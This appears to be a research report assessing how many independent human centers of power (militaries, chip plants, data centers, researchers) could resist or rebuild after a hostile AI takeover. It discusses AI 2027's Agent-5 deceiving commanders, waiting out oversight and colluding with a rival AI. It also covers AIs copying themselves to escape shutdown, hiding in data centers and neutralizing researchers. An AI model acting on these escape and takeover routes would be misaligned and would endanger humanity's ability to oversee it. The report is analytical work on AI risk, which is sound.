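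These cases are weaker evidence about resistance to an AI than they may appear. Somalia's military budget of $199 million is about 0.007% of the world total, so al-Shabab has not been holding out against an industrial power. The Houthis have had support from a state. A militia facing an AI that controlled industry could hide, hold remote ground and damage equipment that came near it. But it would have trouble getting heavier weapons than it could make or capture, and it could not stop the AI from building more equipment elsewhere.

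Armed civilians are the weakest case, because owning weapons does not give them leaders, a plan or a way to feed themselves while they fight. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* claims that individuals would offer almost no resistance after their governments lost, which is plausible for people who stay unorganized. Those who did organize would become a militia, with a militia's strengths and limits.

Armed populations have troubled human occupiers partly because the occupiers needed local workers and taxes, or feared a political backlash if they killed civilians. A hostile AI would have some of the same problems while it still needed human workers. Once it no longer needed them, it could leave armed towns alone and take control of everything around them. The people in those towns would then have no say over the world's future, even if nobody had defeated them in battle.

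### One command for two armies

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several co-authors, describes how the number of militaries might stop mattering. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI system, Agent-5, whose goals differ from those of its makers. By December 2027 Agent-5 could perhaps stage an open coup, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down.

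During 2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons and that only an AI can produce a defense in time. A Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same case in Beijing. The commanders overcome their reluctance to take humans out of decisions, and they speed up the use of AI in their forces. Both countries set up special zones where AI plans the factories, which are making a million robots a month by the end of the year.

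In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace agreement under which a single new system, Consensus-1, will replace them and serve both nations. The governments accept, but the actual deal is between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits goals from each. It now runs the military hardware of the United States and China and has no rival. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone within hours, and its drones hunt down the survivors. In this report's terms, the scenario is disempowerment followed by extermination.

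The other 170 or so militaries do almost nothing in this story. The rest of the world watches the buildup in horror at first, but by late 2029 its governments are accepting new zones on their territory because the early investors have become so rich. Consensus-1 neutralizes those states mostly by buying them off, and their armies don't have to fight until it is far too late.

According to SIPRI's figures for 2025, the United States and China together account for 45% of world military spending. If they had one commander, the effective number would fall from 7.4 to 4.7. If the thirteen states that buy most of their imported arms from the United States also came under that commander, the share would rise to 63% and the effective number would fall to 2.5, but several large forces would remain outside.

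The scenario depends on growth that does not appear in today's budgets. By the scenario's estimate, the automated economy could double in about a year without outside trade, and faster with it. As a rough illustration, suppose that American and Chinese forces doubled every year while all others stayed the same. After two years the joint command would have 76% of the world's military strength, and the effective number would be 1.7. The other militaries become irrelevant because of this difference in growth rates, so the dispute about them is largely about whether they could keep up.

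### Could forces outside its control stop it?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticizes the AI 2027 scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) for giving the leading AI enormous new powers while hardly improving other people's defenses. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with sensors and air filters. He also expects new manufacturing methods to let communities make much more of what they need locally and so depend less on distant suppliers.

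Buterin names three conditions for such defenses to protect more than a few enthusiasts. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to break into every country's or city's defenses at once. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

He thinks the first condition could go either way. Some countries have one national police command and others have many local forces, and governments will have to choose again as they adapt security to advanced AI. They might all come to depend on one contractor (his example is the American software company Palantir), or they might combine local technology with open-source software that anyone can inspect. He argues that this might deter an attack, though not that it would bring an easy victory. In his view, an AI that already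 holds a powerful position has much to lose, so it might not attack at all if there were a high chance that the attack would partly fail.

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it in the comments. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he agrees that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, total defeat. He also concedes that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. But he denies that the measures would stop Consensus-1 from winning that war. Even if France's power grid and networks resisted intrusion, he writes, France would still have to beat a huge force of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

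Few states are better placed than France to fight alone. It is the second-largest arms exporter, is not among the 40 largest importers, and has its own nuclear weapons. But the United States and China together spent 19 times as much on their militaries in 2025 as France, which spent $68 billion. If their forces doubled twice while France's stayed the same, the ratio would be 76 to one. A state with a smaller arms industry would be in a worse position, and the strength of a city police force would be negligible by comparison.

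France might not have to win such a war outright. It could try to make conquest too damaging to be worthwhile, or join other states that were still independent. If it survived with its farms, universities and factories, its people would still decide some of their own future, so humanity would not be completely disempowered. Kokotajlo's standard is still the right one for the longer term, because Consensus-1 would run nearly everything outside France and could grow faster. Unless France could catch up or find allies who could, it would stay independent only as long as Consensus-1 had a reason to tolerate it.

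In the same discussion, Tom Davidson pointed out that new physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a defending AI six months behind might still be good enough. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too long and expected leading companies to merge or squeeze out their rivals before then. He said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI.

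The commenter abramdemski argued that even a well-distributed defense could fail if the AIs it guards against supply its equipment. In the scenario, the best AIs are all on the same side, and they would also design the filters, sensors and weapons meant to protect people from them. They could fail to produce the ones that mattered, or make them badly. A village could own its defenses and train its own guards and still depend on Consensus-1 for equipment. Buterin's local forces would be independent only if they had another source of technology, which is why he wants advanced AI to spread more widely.

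Buterin does not fully address another weakness of deterrence, which is that the AI can wait. Fear of failure already deters Agent-5 in the scenario, and it responds by building up its position until failure is unlikely. More independent forces would probably make it wait longer. A delay would help humanity if people used it to discover the danger or build up their own strength, but it would help the AI if its factories kept growing faster than everyone else's. The speed of AI progress therefore matters more than when it begins. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organization, similarly states that its plot depends more on how fast AI improves than on the year.

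Buterin's argument is strongest before the two largest militaries hand over command. An AI without an army would have to worry about every force that might discover it, including small ones that could warn the rest. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger afterwards, when hundreds of small forces would face an opponent that could outproduce all of them together. Having many small centers would therefore help much less if they began to prepare only after the handover.

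It may be most useful to create independent forces inside the largest militaries. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, doubted that AI-equipped American police could ever match the national military, but he suggested that different military units might use AI from different companies. He worried that all of those systems might be hostile and work together. Kokotajlo thought the United States could arrange its forces to withstand a hostile AI but would not, because this would slow it down in the race with China and because its leaders would already trust the AI they had.

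The arithmetic supports Finnveden's idea, since dividing the American military into two independent halves would raise the world's effective number from 7.4 to 12.3, while adding a hundred forces the size of Costa Rica's would barely change it. But using software from two companies would make the halves only partly independent, because both would still obey one president and draw on the same depots. Separating them completely would give one country two armies that might someday fight each other.

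## Chip plants and data centers

If two halves of an army bought their AI from different companies, both would probably still run it on chips from the same manufacturer. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the chips used for the most advanced AI, and a few American companies own most of the data centers that house them. People would need this equipment to build an AI that could oppose a hostile one, but the hostile AI would also need it to run.

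Neither a chip plant nor a data center is a center of power on its own, because its staff could not defend it or feed themselves for long. Each belongs to the company and the government that control it. Counting these sites helps show how many human centers of power could still make or use advanced AI if they lost access to everyone else's plants and data centers.

### From 1,600 plants to three companies

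SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), a database from the chip-equipment industry's trade association, covers 1,612 chip plants and production lines, including 150 that have not yet started volume production. Most make ordinary chips for products such as cars, appliances and power supplies. The OECD's *The chip landscape* sorts 810 working plants by the products they could make in September 2025. Only 48 could make advanced logic, meaning processors from the generations labeled below 20 nanometers. These labels once described the size of a transistor's parts but are now largely marketing names.

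AI needs the newest generations of chips, and according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026), only three companies can still compete to make them: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and Intel had 2-nanometer products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, so they could make at least some of what TSMC makes. But the report also describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so if TSMC stopped work, the other two would have few idle machines to take over its orders.

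TSMC's *Fab Capacity* lists 16 plants, 11 in Taiwan and five in China, Japan and the United States. (TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists two fewer large plants in Taiwan.) The newest plants are closer together. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five 2-nanometer plants are starting up in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* places all the 2-nanometer plants that are running or about to start in two cities, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Under the test of separate location, the five plants count as two, or as one in any event that affects the whole island.

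According to OECD figures, Taiwan can process 1.55 million wafers (the silicon discs that plants turn into chips) of advanced logic a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. The world's 48 advanced-logic plants average 72,000 wafers each, or about 3.5 million in total, so Taiwan's share is 45%. The effective number of places is roughly 3.4 to 3.7, depending on how the remaining fifth of capacity is divided among other places. For processors of 20 nanometers and above, which 244 plants can make, the same method gives 4.4 to 5.1. Survivors who needed chips for radios, pumps and machine tools would have more places to get them than survivors who wanted to build AI.

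New plants will spread advanced production a little. If every project in the OECD's data goes ahead, Taiwan's share will fall to about 40% and the American share will rise from 24% to about 29%. SemiMedia cites a similar estimate for the American share, 28% by 2030, from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. But TSMC and Samsung own some of the American plants, which limits how much independence those plants add. A TSMC plant in Arizona counts as a separate location, but it is run from Taiwan and uses machines from the same suppliers as the plants there.

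### One chip, step by step

An AI chip begins as a design. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) tracks the flagship chips of five designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States, and Huawei in China. Designers of advanced chips rely largely on software from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

A plant then prints the design on a wafer with light, a step called lithography. The OECD says that chip generations of 5 nanometers and below require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them.

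Machines in the plant then build up the transistors and wiring layer by layer, in hundreds of steps over several months. TSMC does this for all four American designers. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The last step is packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this for AI chips, although Intel and some specialist firms offer alternatives.

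| Step | Main suppliers for advanced AI chips | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three: Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Design | Five: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
| Lithography machines | One: ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Three: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
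| Packaging | One dominant: TSMC | Taiwan |

A finished chip needs every one of these steps, so a memory maker cannot replace a lithography company. The chain has only as much redundancy as the step with the fewest suppliers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are based in different countries, but all three buy their most important machines from ASML, so they fail the test of separate supplies. This would hardly matter over a few months, because the machines they already own would keep running, but over a decade the three manufacturers are closer to one center than to three.

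China is closest to having a second chain. It has its own chip designers and about 11% of the world's advanced logic capacity, but it cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States. If China completed its own chain, there would be two independent chains instead of one, which would do more for humanity's ability to rebuild than dozens of new plants that depend on ASML.

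### How long replacement takes

TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021. High-volume production started there in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years later, according to a company statement quoted by SemiWiki. The second plant is taking longer. Manufacturing Dive reported in early 2026 that the building was complete and that the machines would go in later that year. TrendForce expects the first 3-nanometer chips from Arizona in 2027 at the earliest, about five years after construction started.

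Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* puts the cost of a new leading-edge plant at over $30 billion. TSMC built its Arizona plants in peacetime, with experienced engineers and all its suppliers operating. A government rebuilding after the loss of Taiwan or the Netherlands would need much longer, since it would first have to recreate the chipmaking machines.

Data centers are quicker to build than chip plants. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. But they need AI processors, which last about five to seven years according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. If all the leading-edge plants closed, existing data centers could keep running for several years. A replacement plant might just be ready before their chips failed, if work on it began at once and its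 suppliers survived. The same schedule would apply to an AI that had lost the plants, so neither side could rely on existing chips indefinitely.

### Where the AI chips are

Most of the world's thousands of data centers store records and run websites, and could not train a leading AI. Epoch AI's database of large groups of AI chips has over 500 entries. In September 2026, its detailed survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

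Training a leading model takes a very large site, or several working together, but running a copy takes far less. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, calculate that a standard cabinet holds 32 of the widely used H100 AI chips. One or two cabinets could probably run a large present-day model. There are therefore many more places where an advanced AI could run than places where people could train a new one.

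The chips are much less evenly spread among countries than among sites. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The effective number of countries is therefore 1.8 to 1.9, depending on how the other 18% is divided. China's share is the least certain part of this estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. But even if China had 20% and the American share stayed the same, the effective number would be about 1.8.

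Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the five were equal in size and everyone else's holdings were tiny, the effective number of owners would be 9.9. The real figure must be lower, because the five differ in size and some other owners are large.

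| What is counted | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for ordinary processors, by place | China, 37% | 4.4–5.1 |
| Capacity for advanced processors, by place | Taiwan, 45% | 3.4–3.7 |
| AI computing power, by country | United States, 72% | 1.8–1.9 |
| AI computing power, by owner | Five companies, 71% together | Below 9.9 |
| AI computing power, by site | 86 sites, 44% together | Below 440 |

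Which count matters most depends on the threat. A fire or a power cut affects one site, so the last row matters most for accidents and local attacks. A bad decision by a company's management affects all of its sites. A lawful order from the US government could reach all five big owners, since all are American, and most of the world's AI chips are on American soil. Several hundred sites might therefore be no more of an obstacle than one to an AI that had deceived or captured the US government.

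The companies that develop AI are less independent of one another than their rivalry suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use. Two of them may rent from the same cloud company, whose staff could cut off both. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that a lot of the world's AI computing power is used outside the top developers. Governments might use it to build a rival AI after an emergency. A hostile AI that had escaped its developer could also try to run on it.

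### Equipment that both sides need

A hostile AI would have less reason to destroy data centers than an army has to destroy enemy tanks, because the AI needs data centers to run. It would do better to capture them intact. An AI already running inside a data center might not need to do anything visible, because the operators would keep paying for electricity and replacing faulty parts as long as they believed the system was doing its job.

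People have the opposite incentive once they know that an AI is hostile. Vermeer's advice to cut power to particular data centers depends on people still controlling the switches. Switching off one building causes little disruption, but switching off most of a country's sites would also stop the cloud services that hospitals, banks and armed forces use, along with any AI that people were using for their own defense. Officials might therefore hesitate, especially if the evidence was disputed, which would give the AI more time to copy itself elsewhere.

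The two sides also need different amounts of equipment. The AI can survive on a few server cabinets with power and someone to maintain them. People who wanted to train a rival from scratch would need one of the largest data centers, months of work and confidence that the result would be on their side. They could narrow this gap by storing copies of AI systems they already trusted and running them on modest hardware. A government with one good data center and a trustworthy model in storage would be a more useful center of power than one with ten data centers that all depended on a foreign supplier.

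### Could a hostile AI do without people?

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a much more powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within one second. AI Impacts replied that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably stop working too. People run the power plants, repair the grid and make its spare parts. They also make the AI's chips, through a supply chain in which each step has only a few important companies and much of the skill needed is in engineers' heads. With nobody left to do this work, the chips would fail within years and the power probably much sooner.

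AI Impacts considers several ways the AI could get these jobs done. It might learn to do them all itself, but then its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. It could test them first, but people would notice it building chips or running a power grid much more easily than they would notice a hidden intention. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, because most people have such hands and still cannot do a chip engineer's job. Or the AI could persuade or force the right people to work for it until it could replace them. AI Impacts thinks this would be harder than winning over a smaller, less scattered group.

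One reader of the essay agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time, but complained that the essay overstated the obstacles because its author had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The obstacles have several partial solutions. Today's supply chains are designed for low cost and huge volume, and an AI that needed only enough chips for itself could use slower, simpler methods. It could salvage chips from abandoned data centers, which would give it more time before it had to make new ones. It could also leave some people alive to work for it.

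The point about detection is also weak because it assumes that people would be alarmed to see an AI running chip plants and power stations. If robots did the work more cheaply, companies would buy them and governments would probably welcome the investment, as in AI 2027. An AI could then openly learn every skill it needed. It also would not have to persuade each engineer, since most employees carry out reasonable instructions from whoever pays them.

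The argument is still a sound reason to doubt a sudden extermination in the near future. No AI can yet replace the people who build and run its hardware, and an AI with long-term goals would have a strong motive to wait until it could. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not care about its own survival, though such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

None of this protects people much against disempowerment. An AI could control governments and companies while people continued to run the grid, and those workers would have no more say over the future than power station staff have over national policy. They would have some bargaining power, because a strike could hurt the AI, but only if they knew who they were working for and could act together. That power would shrink as robots took over their jobs.

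### Shutting down the internet

Switching off data centers one at a time may not be enough if the AI has spread. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers, and a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to other servers. Cutting the connections between servers might stop the copying and keep the copies from coordinating. In his RAND paper, Vermeer asks whether the United States could cut connections across the whole internet, alone and at short notice. He considers interfering with the routing of traffic, the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses, and the physical connections.

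No central switch controls internet traffic. Shutting it down would require controlling nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Even then, a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.

Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers of the internet's address directory. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many networks keep their own records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day if the root servers went down. The directory exists mainly because people remember names better than numbers, and Vermeer doubts that losing it would stop an AI that could use the numeric addresses directly.

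Physical connections are the most numerous. Counts of active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, range from 1,000 to 1,500, and there were more than 600 active or planned undersea cables in early 2025. Large companies also have private links, and satellites provide more routes. Vermeer judges that disconnecting everything in time to matter would be physically impossible. Closing the busiest connections could slow traffic badly and cut off some regions, but the remaining traffic would probably get through by other routes.

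Even a completely successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. People would still have to clear it from every machine it had reached, and organize that work without the internet. They would also have lost much of what keeps utilities, finance, public safety and the armed forces running. By the tests of independence, a shutdown would cut human centers off from one another just when they most needed to share information.

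Vermeer also considers software that would spread across the network and fight the AI by using up the computing power it needs or by finding and deleting the AI's copies. He regards this as speculative and warns that people might lose control of the software too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world, so prevention matters most.

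A shutdown would be more practical if the main governments agreed on a plan and built ways to disconnect quickly. But many independent network operators would have to take part, and the hostile AI might influence some of them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also be prepared to disable one another's AI. Mutual assured AI malfunction, a doctrine that dates from 2025 and takes its name from nuclear mutual assured destruction, is based on the premise that no major power could safely let a rival reach overwhelming superiority in AI. The rival might use that superiority to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of its AI. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the rival's project, covertly at first and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking its data centers. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for superiority.

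The doctrine's advocates also want states to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would monitor shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. Such records would also help in an emergency with a rogue AI, because people cannot switch off a data center they do not know about.

Clancy and Naugle report that Iran deliberately hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data center in the Emirates but did not attack it. Clancy and Naugle expect states to start tracking one another's data centers much as Cold War planners tracked airfields and missile silos. Iran's strikes show that a state will attack data centers in wartime, but they are weak evidence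 for the deterrence doctrine, because Iran was fighting a wider conflict and was not trying to stop a rival from reaching superior AI.

For the doctrine to work, a state must notice in time that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and the signs may be unclear. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual, and much of it consists of ideas and software that satellites cannot detect. A state that strikes too early starts an unnecessary conflict, but if it waits too long, the model may already exist in many copies. The rival could also retaliate.

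Under this arrangement, if a hostile AI deceived one government into leaving its data centers on, a rival government might shut them down. Several independent states would then each have some ability to stop an AI that the others had failed to notice. This advantage disappears if the rivals rely on the same AI for their intelligence, or if AI systems on both sides cooperate, as they do in AI 2027. A hostile AI could also exploit the doctrine by persuading one government to sabotage the only project that might have produced a competing AI.

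Sabotage would achieve less against the more resilient AI industry that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. An obvious way to build one is to spread computers over more sites, companies and countries, which would also make it harder for a hostile AI to take them all from people. But it would give an escaped AI more places to hide and make it harder to shut down, because fifty owners in thirty countries probably could not agree on a shutdown in an afternoon, as five companies in one country can.

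Spreading chip plants and data centers across more sites would help people most if it happened early and if each new site had its own staff, software and power supply. If the same model ran at all of them, the extra sites would give it more places to run without giving people another independent center. There are already enough sites to make a complete shutdown difficult, but ownership and manufacturing are so concentrated that people would have few separate places from which to start again.

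## Research communities and the knowledge to rebuild

If people lost every leading chip plant, the knowledge of how to build one would survive for a time in books, files and engineers' memories. Researchers cannot hold territory, so they count mainly toward the ability to rebuild. Few of the millions of researchers could train an advanced AI or run a modern chip plant, and those few have left much of what they know unwritten.

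### Nine million researchers

UNESCO estimated that the world had about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018. That was 13.7% more than in 2014, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). The European Union had just under a quarter of them, China about a fifth and the United States about a sixth. If the EU counts as one center, the effective number of centers is between 5.5 and 8, depending on how the remaining two fifths are divided. Researchers are spread much more evenly than warheads or AI chips.

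The number of researchers is probably higher now. DevelopmentAid's *Research and innovation workforce keeps expanding across the OECD* reports that researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of employment in the average OECD country between 2015 and 2024. These figures count researchers in every field, historians and chip engineers alike, but leave out technicians and other support staff, who would matter a great deal in any rebuilding. According to the OECD (2026), researchers make up 68% of research staff in its average member country but only 42% in China. China therefore has about 14 support staff for every ten researchers, compared with about five in the average OECD country.

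Far fewer people have helped to train a leading AI model. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500 contributors, and the Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 people for its V3 model. If ten to twenty organizations have teams of that size, roughly 2,000 to 10,000 people have done this work, or at most about one researcher in 900. This is a rough guess, since credits include people with minor roles and teams have probably grown. Many of them also work in the same few cities, such as San Francisco, London, Beijing and Hangzhou, so they do poorly on the test of separate location.

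Making leading-edge chips takes a larger workforce. TSMC alone has more than 80,000 employees, but each engineer knows only a few of the hundreds of steps. It therefore makes more sense to count working organizations than engineers, which again gives the three leading manufacturers and ASML.

### Written knowledge and working skill

Anyone can copy explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can put into words, symbols or diagrams. To eliminate the contents of a standard physics textbook, an AI would have to find thousands of copies, including those on private shelves and disconnected hard drives, and deal with everyone who had learned the subject. Digital copies are less independent than they look, because many university libraries subscribe to journals without storing them. Hundreds of libraries may therefore depend on the servers of a few publishers.

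Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. People pass it on through practice, and it can die out with the last people who have it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that even the atomic bomb depends on such skill, and that if the work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent the bomb even if they had the old diagrams.

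A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws part of its evidence from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The basic physics was largely in place at the start, but many practical tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple turned out to be hard.

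MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By these accounts, a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that there were about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but found that he could not. MacKenzie acknowledges that designers had reasons to stress the importance of their own judgment, since some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing.

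The history of other countries' nuclear weapons programs is harder to dismiss as special pleading. A spy passed the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb in 1945, and Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority. Copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

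The history of nuclear weapons suggests that losing tacit knowledge would delay rebuilding by years rather than prevent it, at least for a functioning state with its own industry. Five countries besides the United States had tested a bomb by 1974, each within about ten years of starting, and most had little personal contact with earlier teams. Their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Survivors of an AI takeover would know, as the Soviets did, that a bomb could be built, but they might not have the industry. MacKenzie also considers explicit knowledge durable except in a social catastrophe.

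### Remaking Fogbank

The United States has had to recover a lost manufacturing skill. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began preparing to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead containing a classified material called Fogbank, which nobody had produced in quantity for years. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot facility.

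NNSA planned a new plant and allowed two years to relearn the process there, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, was finished a year later. The trouble cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the technical problem, citing a Los Alamos journal. Staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but their version was purer than the original. The warhead depended on an impurity in the old material, so they had to change the process to put it back. The original makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so even excellent records might not have mentioned it.

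Sources disagree about how much of the delay was due to lost skill. NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), though it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. GAO mostly blamed poor risk management. The Center went further and argued that the case showed bad management, not missing expertise. But better managers would still have needed the two years that the agency had set aside to relearn the process.

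Fogbank is good evidence that lost skills are hard to recover, but weak evidence that they can be lost for good. Recovery took about eight years in a rich country at peace, with some records, a pilot plant and national laboratories. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, many of which could go wrong in a similar way, and survivors would have to relearn them with less help.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including its skills and institutions. An AI could do the same to human chipmaking just by taking over the work, without destroying any written instructions. Engineers would retire, nobody would train to replace them, and after a generation or two people would be unable to follow the instructions, even if they were complete.

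### The threat of a second superintelligence

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that researchers would still be a threat to an AI that had already defeated every army. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thinks it would kill them for the energy and materials they use, and he adds a second reason that would apply even if those resources were worth little.

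People who have just built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could build another. The second AI might have a chance against the first even if the people themselves had none. The first AI could try to secure its infrastructure against any possible rival, or monitor everyone closely enough to prevent them from building one despite their efforts to evade it. Soares expects that killing them would be easier than either. On this argument, a research community is a center of power even when it is disarmed.

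In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts part of this. He thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, since it might struggle to make them harmless any other way, but that a very powerful AI would not have this difficulty. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. Another commenter suggests that several superintelligent police per person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Soares replies that his post addresses only an AI with no concern for people, and that he thinks humanity is unlikely to survive under permanent confinement to a low level of technology.

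Such confinement would still be disempowerment, so both sides imply that an AI seeking lasting control has to neutralize the research communities. They disagree about whether it would have to kill them. Soares's argument works best for an AI that is strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to watch everyone. It is not clear that there is such a stage, because finding every hidden group is a large part of both tasks.

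### Researchers without chips or power

The threat also depends on the chips and electricity available to researchers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This estimate assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A training run of 10^26 operations on N chips would then take 10^26 / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds.

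| H100 chips | Power needed | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (one cabinet) | 45 kilowatts | About 250 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | About 29 days |

A group with 1,000 chips would probably never finish a training run of 10^26 operations, because the chips would wear out first. That may also be far too few operations, and Karnofsky's figure of 10^30 would take 100,000 chips nearly 800 years. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would require, and better training methods could greatly reduce these numbers. But researchers normally find better methods by running many experiments, which also take chips.

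Without advanced chips, researchers could still teach, preserve documents, work on theory and design simpler processors for the older plants that survived. With reliable power and a few decades, they might regain the ability to make advanced chips. But the engineers who had run the last advanced plants would be retiring, and their knowledge could be lost before then.

In the years after a takeover, these limits weaken Soares's argument. An AI that held the leading chip plants and the largest data centers would not have to track nine million researchers. It could watch for sites that used tens of megawatts or for purchases of chipmaking machines, both of which are hard to hide. The argument regains some force over the long run, because an AI relying on this method would have to keep watching forever, and training might eventually take so little hardware and power that it could be done in a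 building nobody would notice.

Researchers would be most dangerous to a hostile AI early on, while several companies still had their own data centers and working teams. A rival company a few months behind might only need to finish a training run already in progress to have a comparable system. But if its researchers had not worked out how to control the first system, they might produce a second hostile one.

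### What open-weight models add

Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware without the developer's permission. Existing copies still work if the developer withdraws the license or goes out of business. Since running a model takes little hardware, a university, a regional government or a remote town with reliable power could have its own advanced AI.

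Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, which companies keep to themselves, by about three months on average. That estimate compares only published models, and companies may have stronger ones that they have not released. A short lag would also matter less after a takeover, because the hostile AI would go on improving while people who had lost their large data centers would be left with roughly the models they already had.

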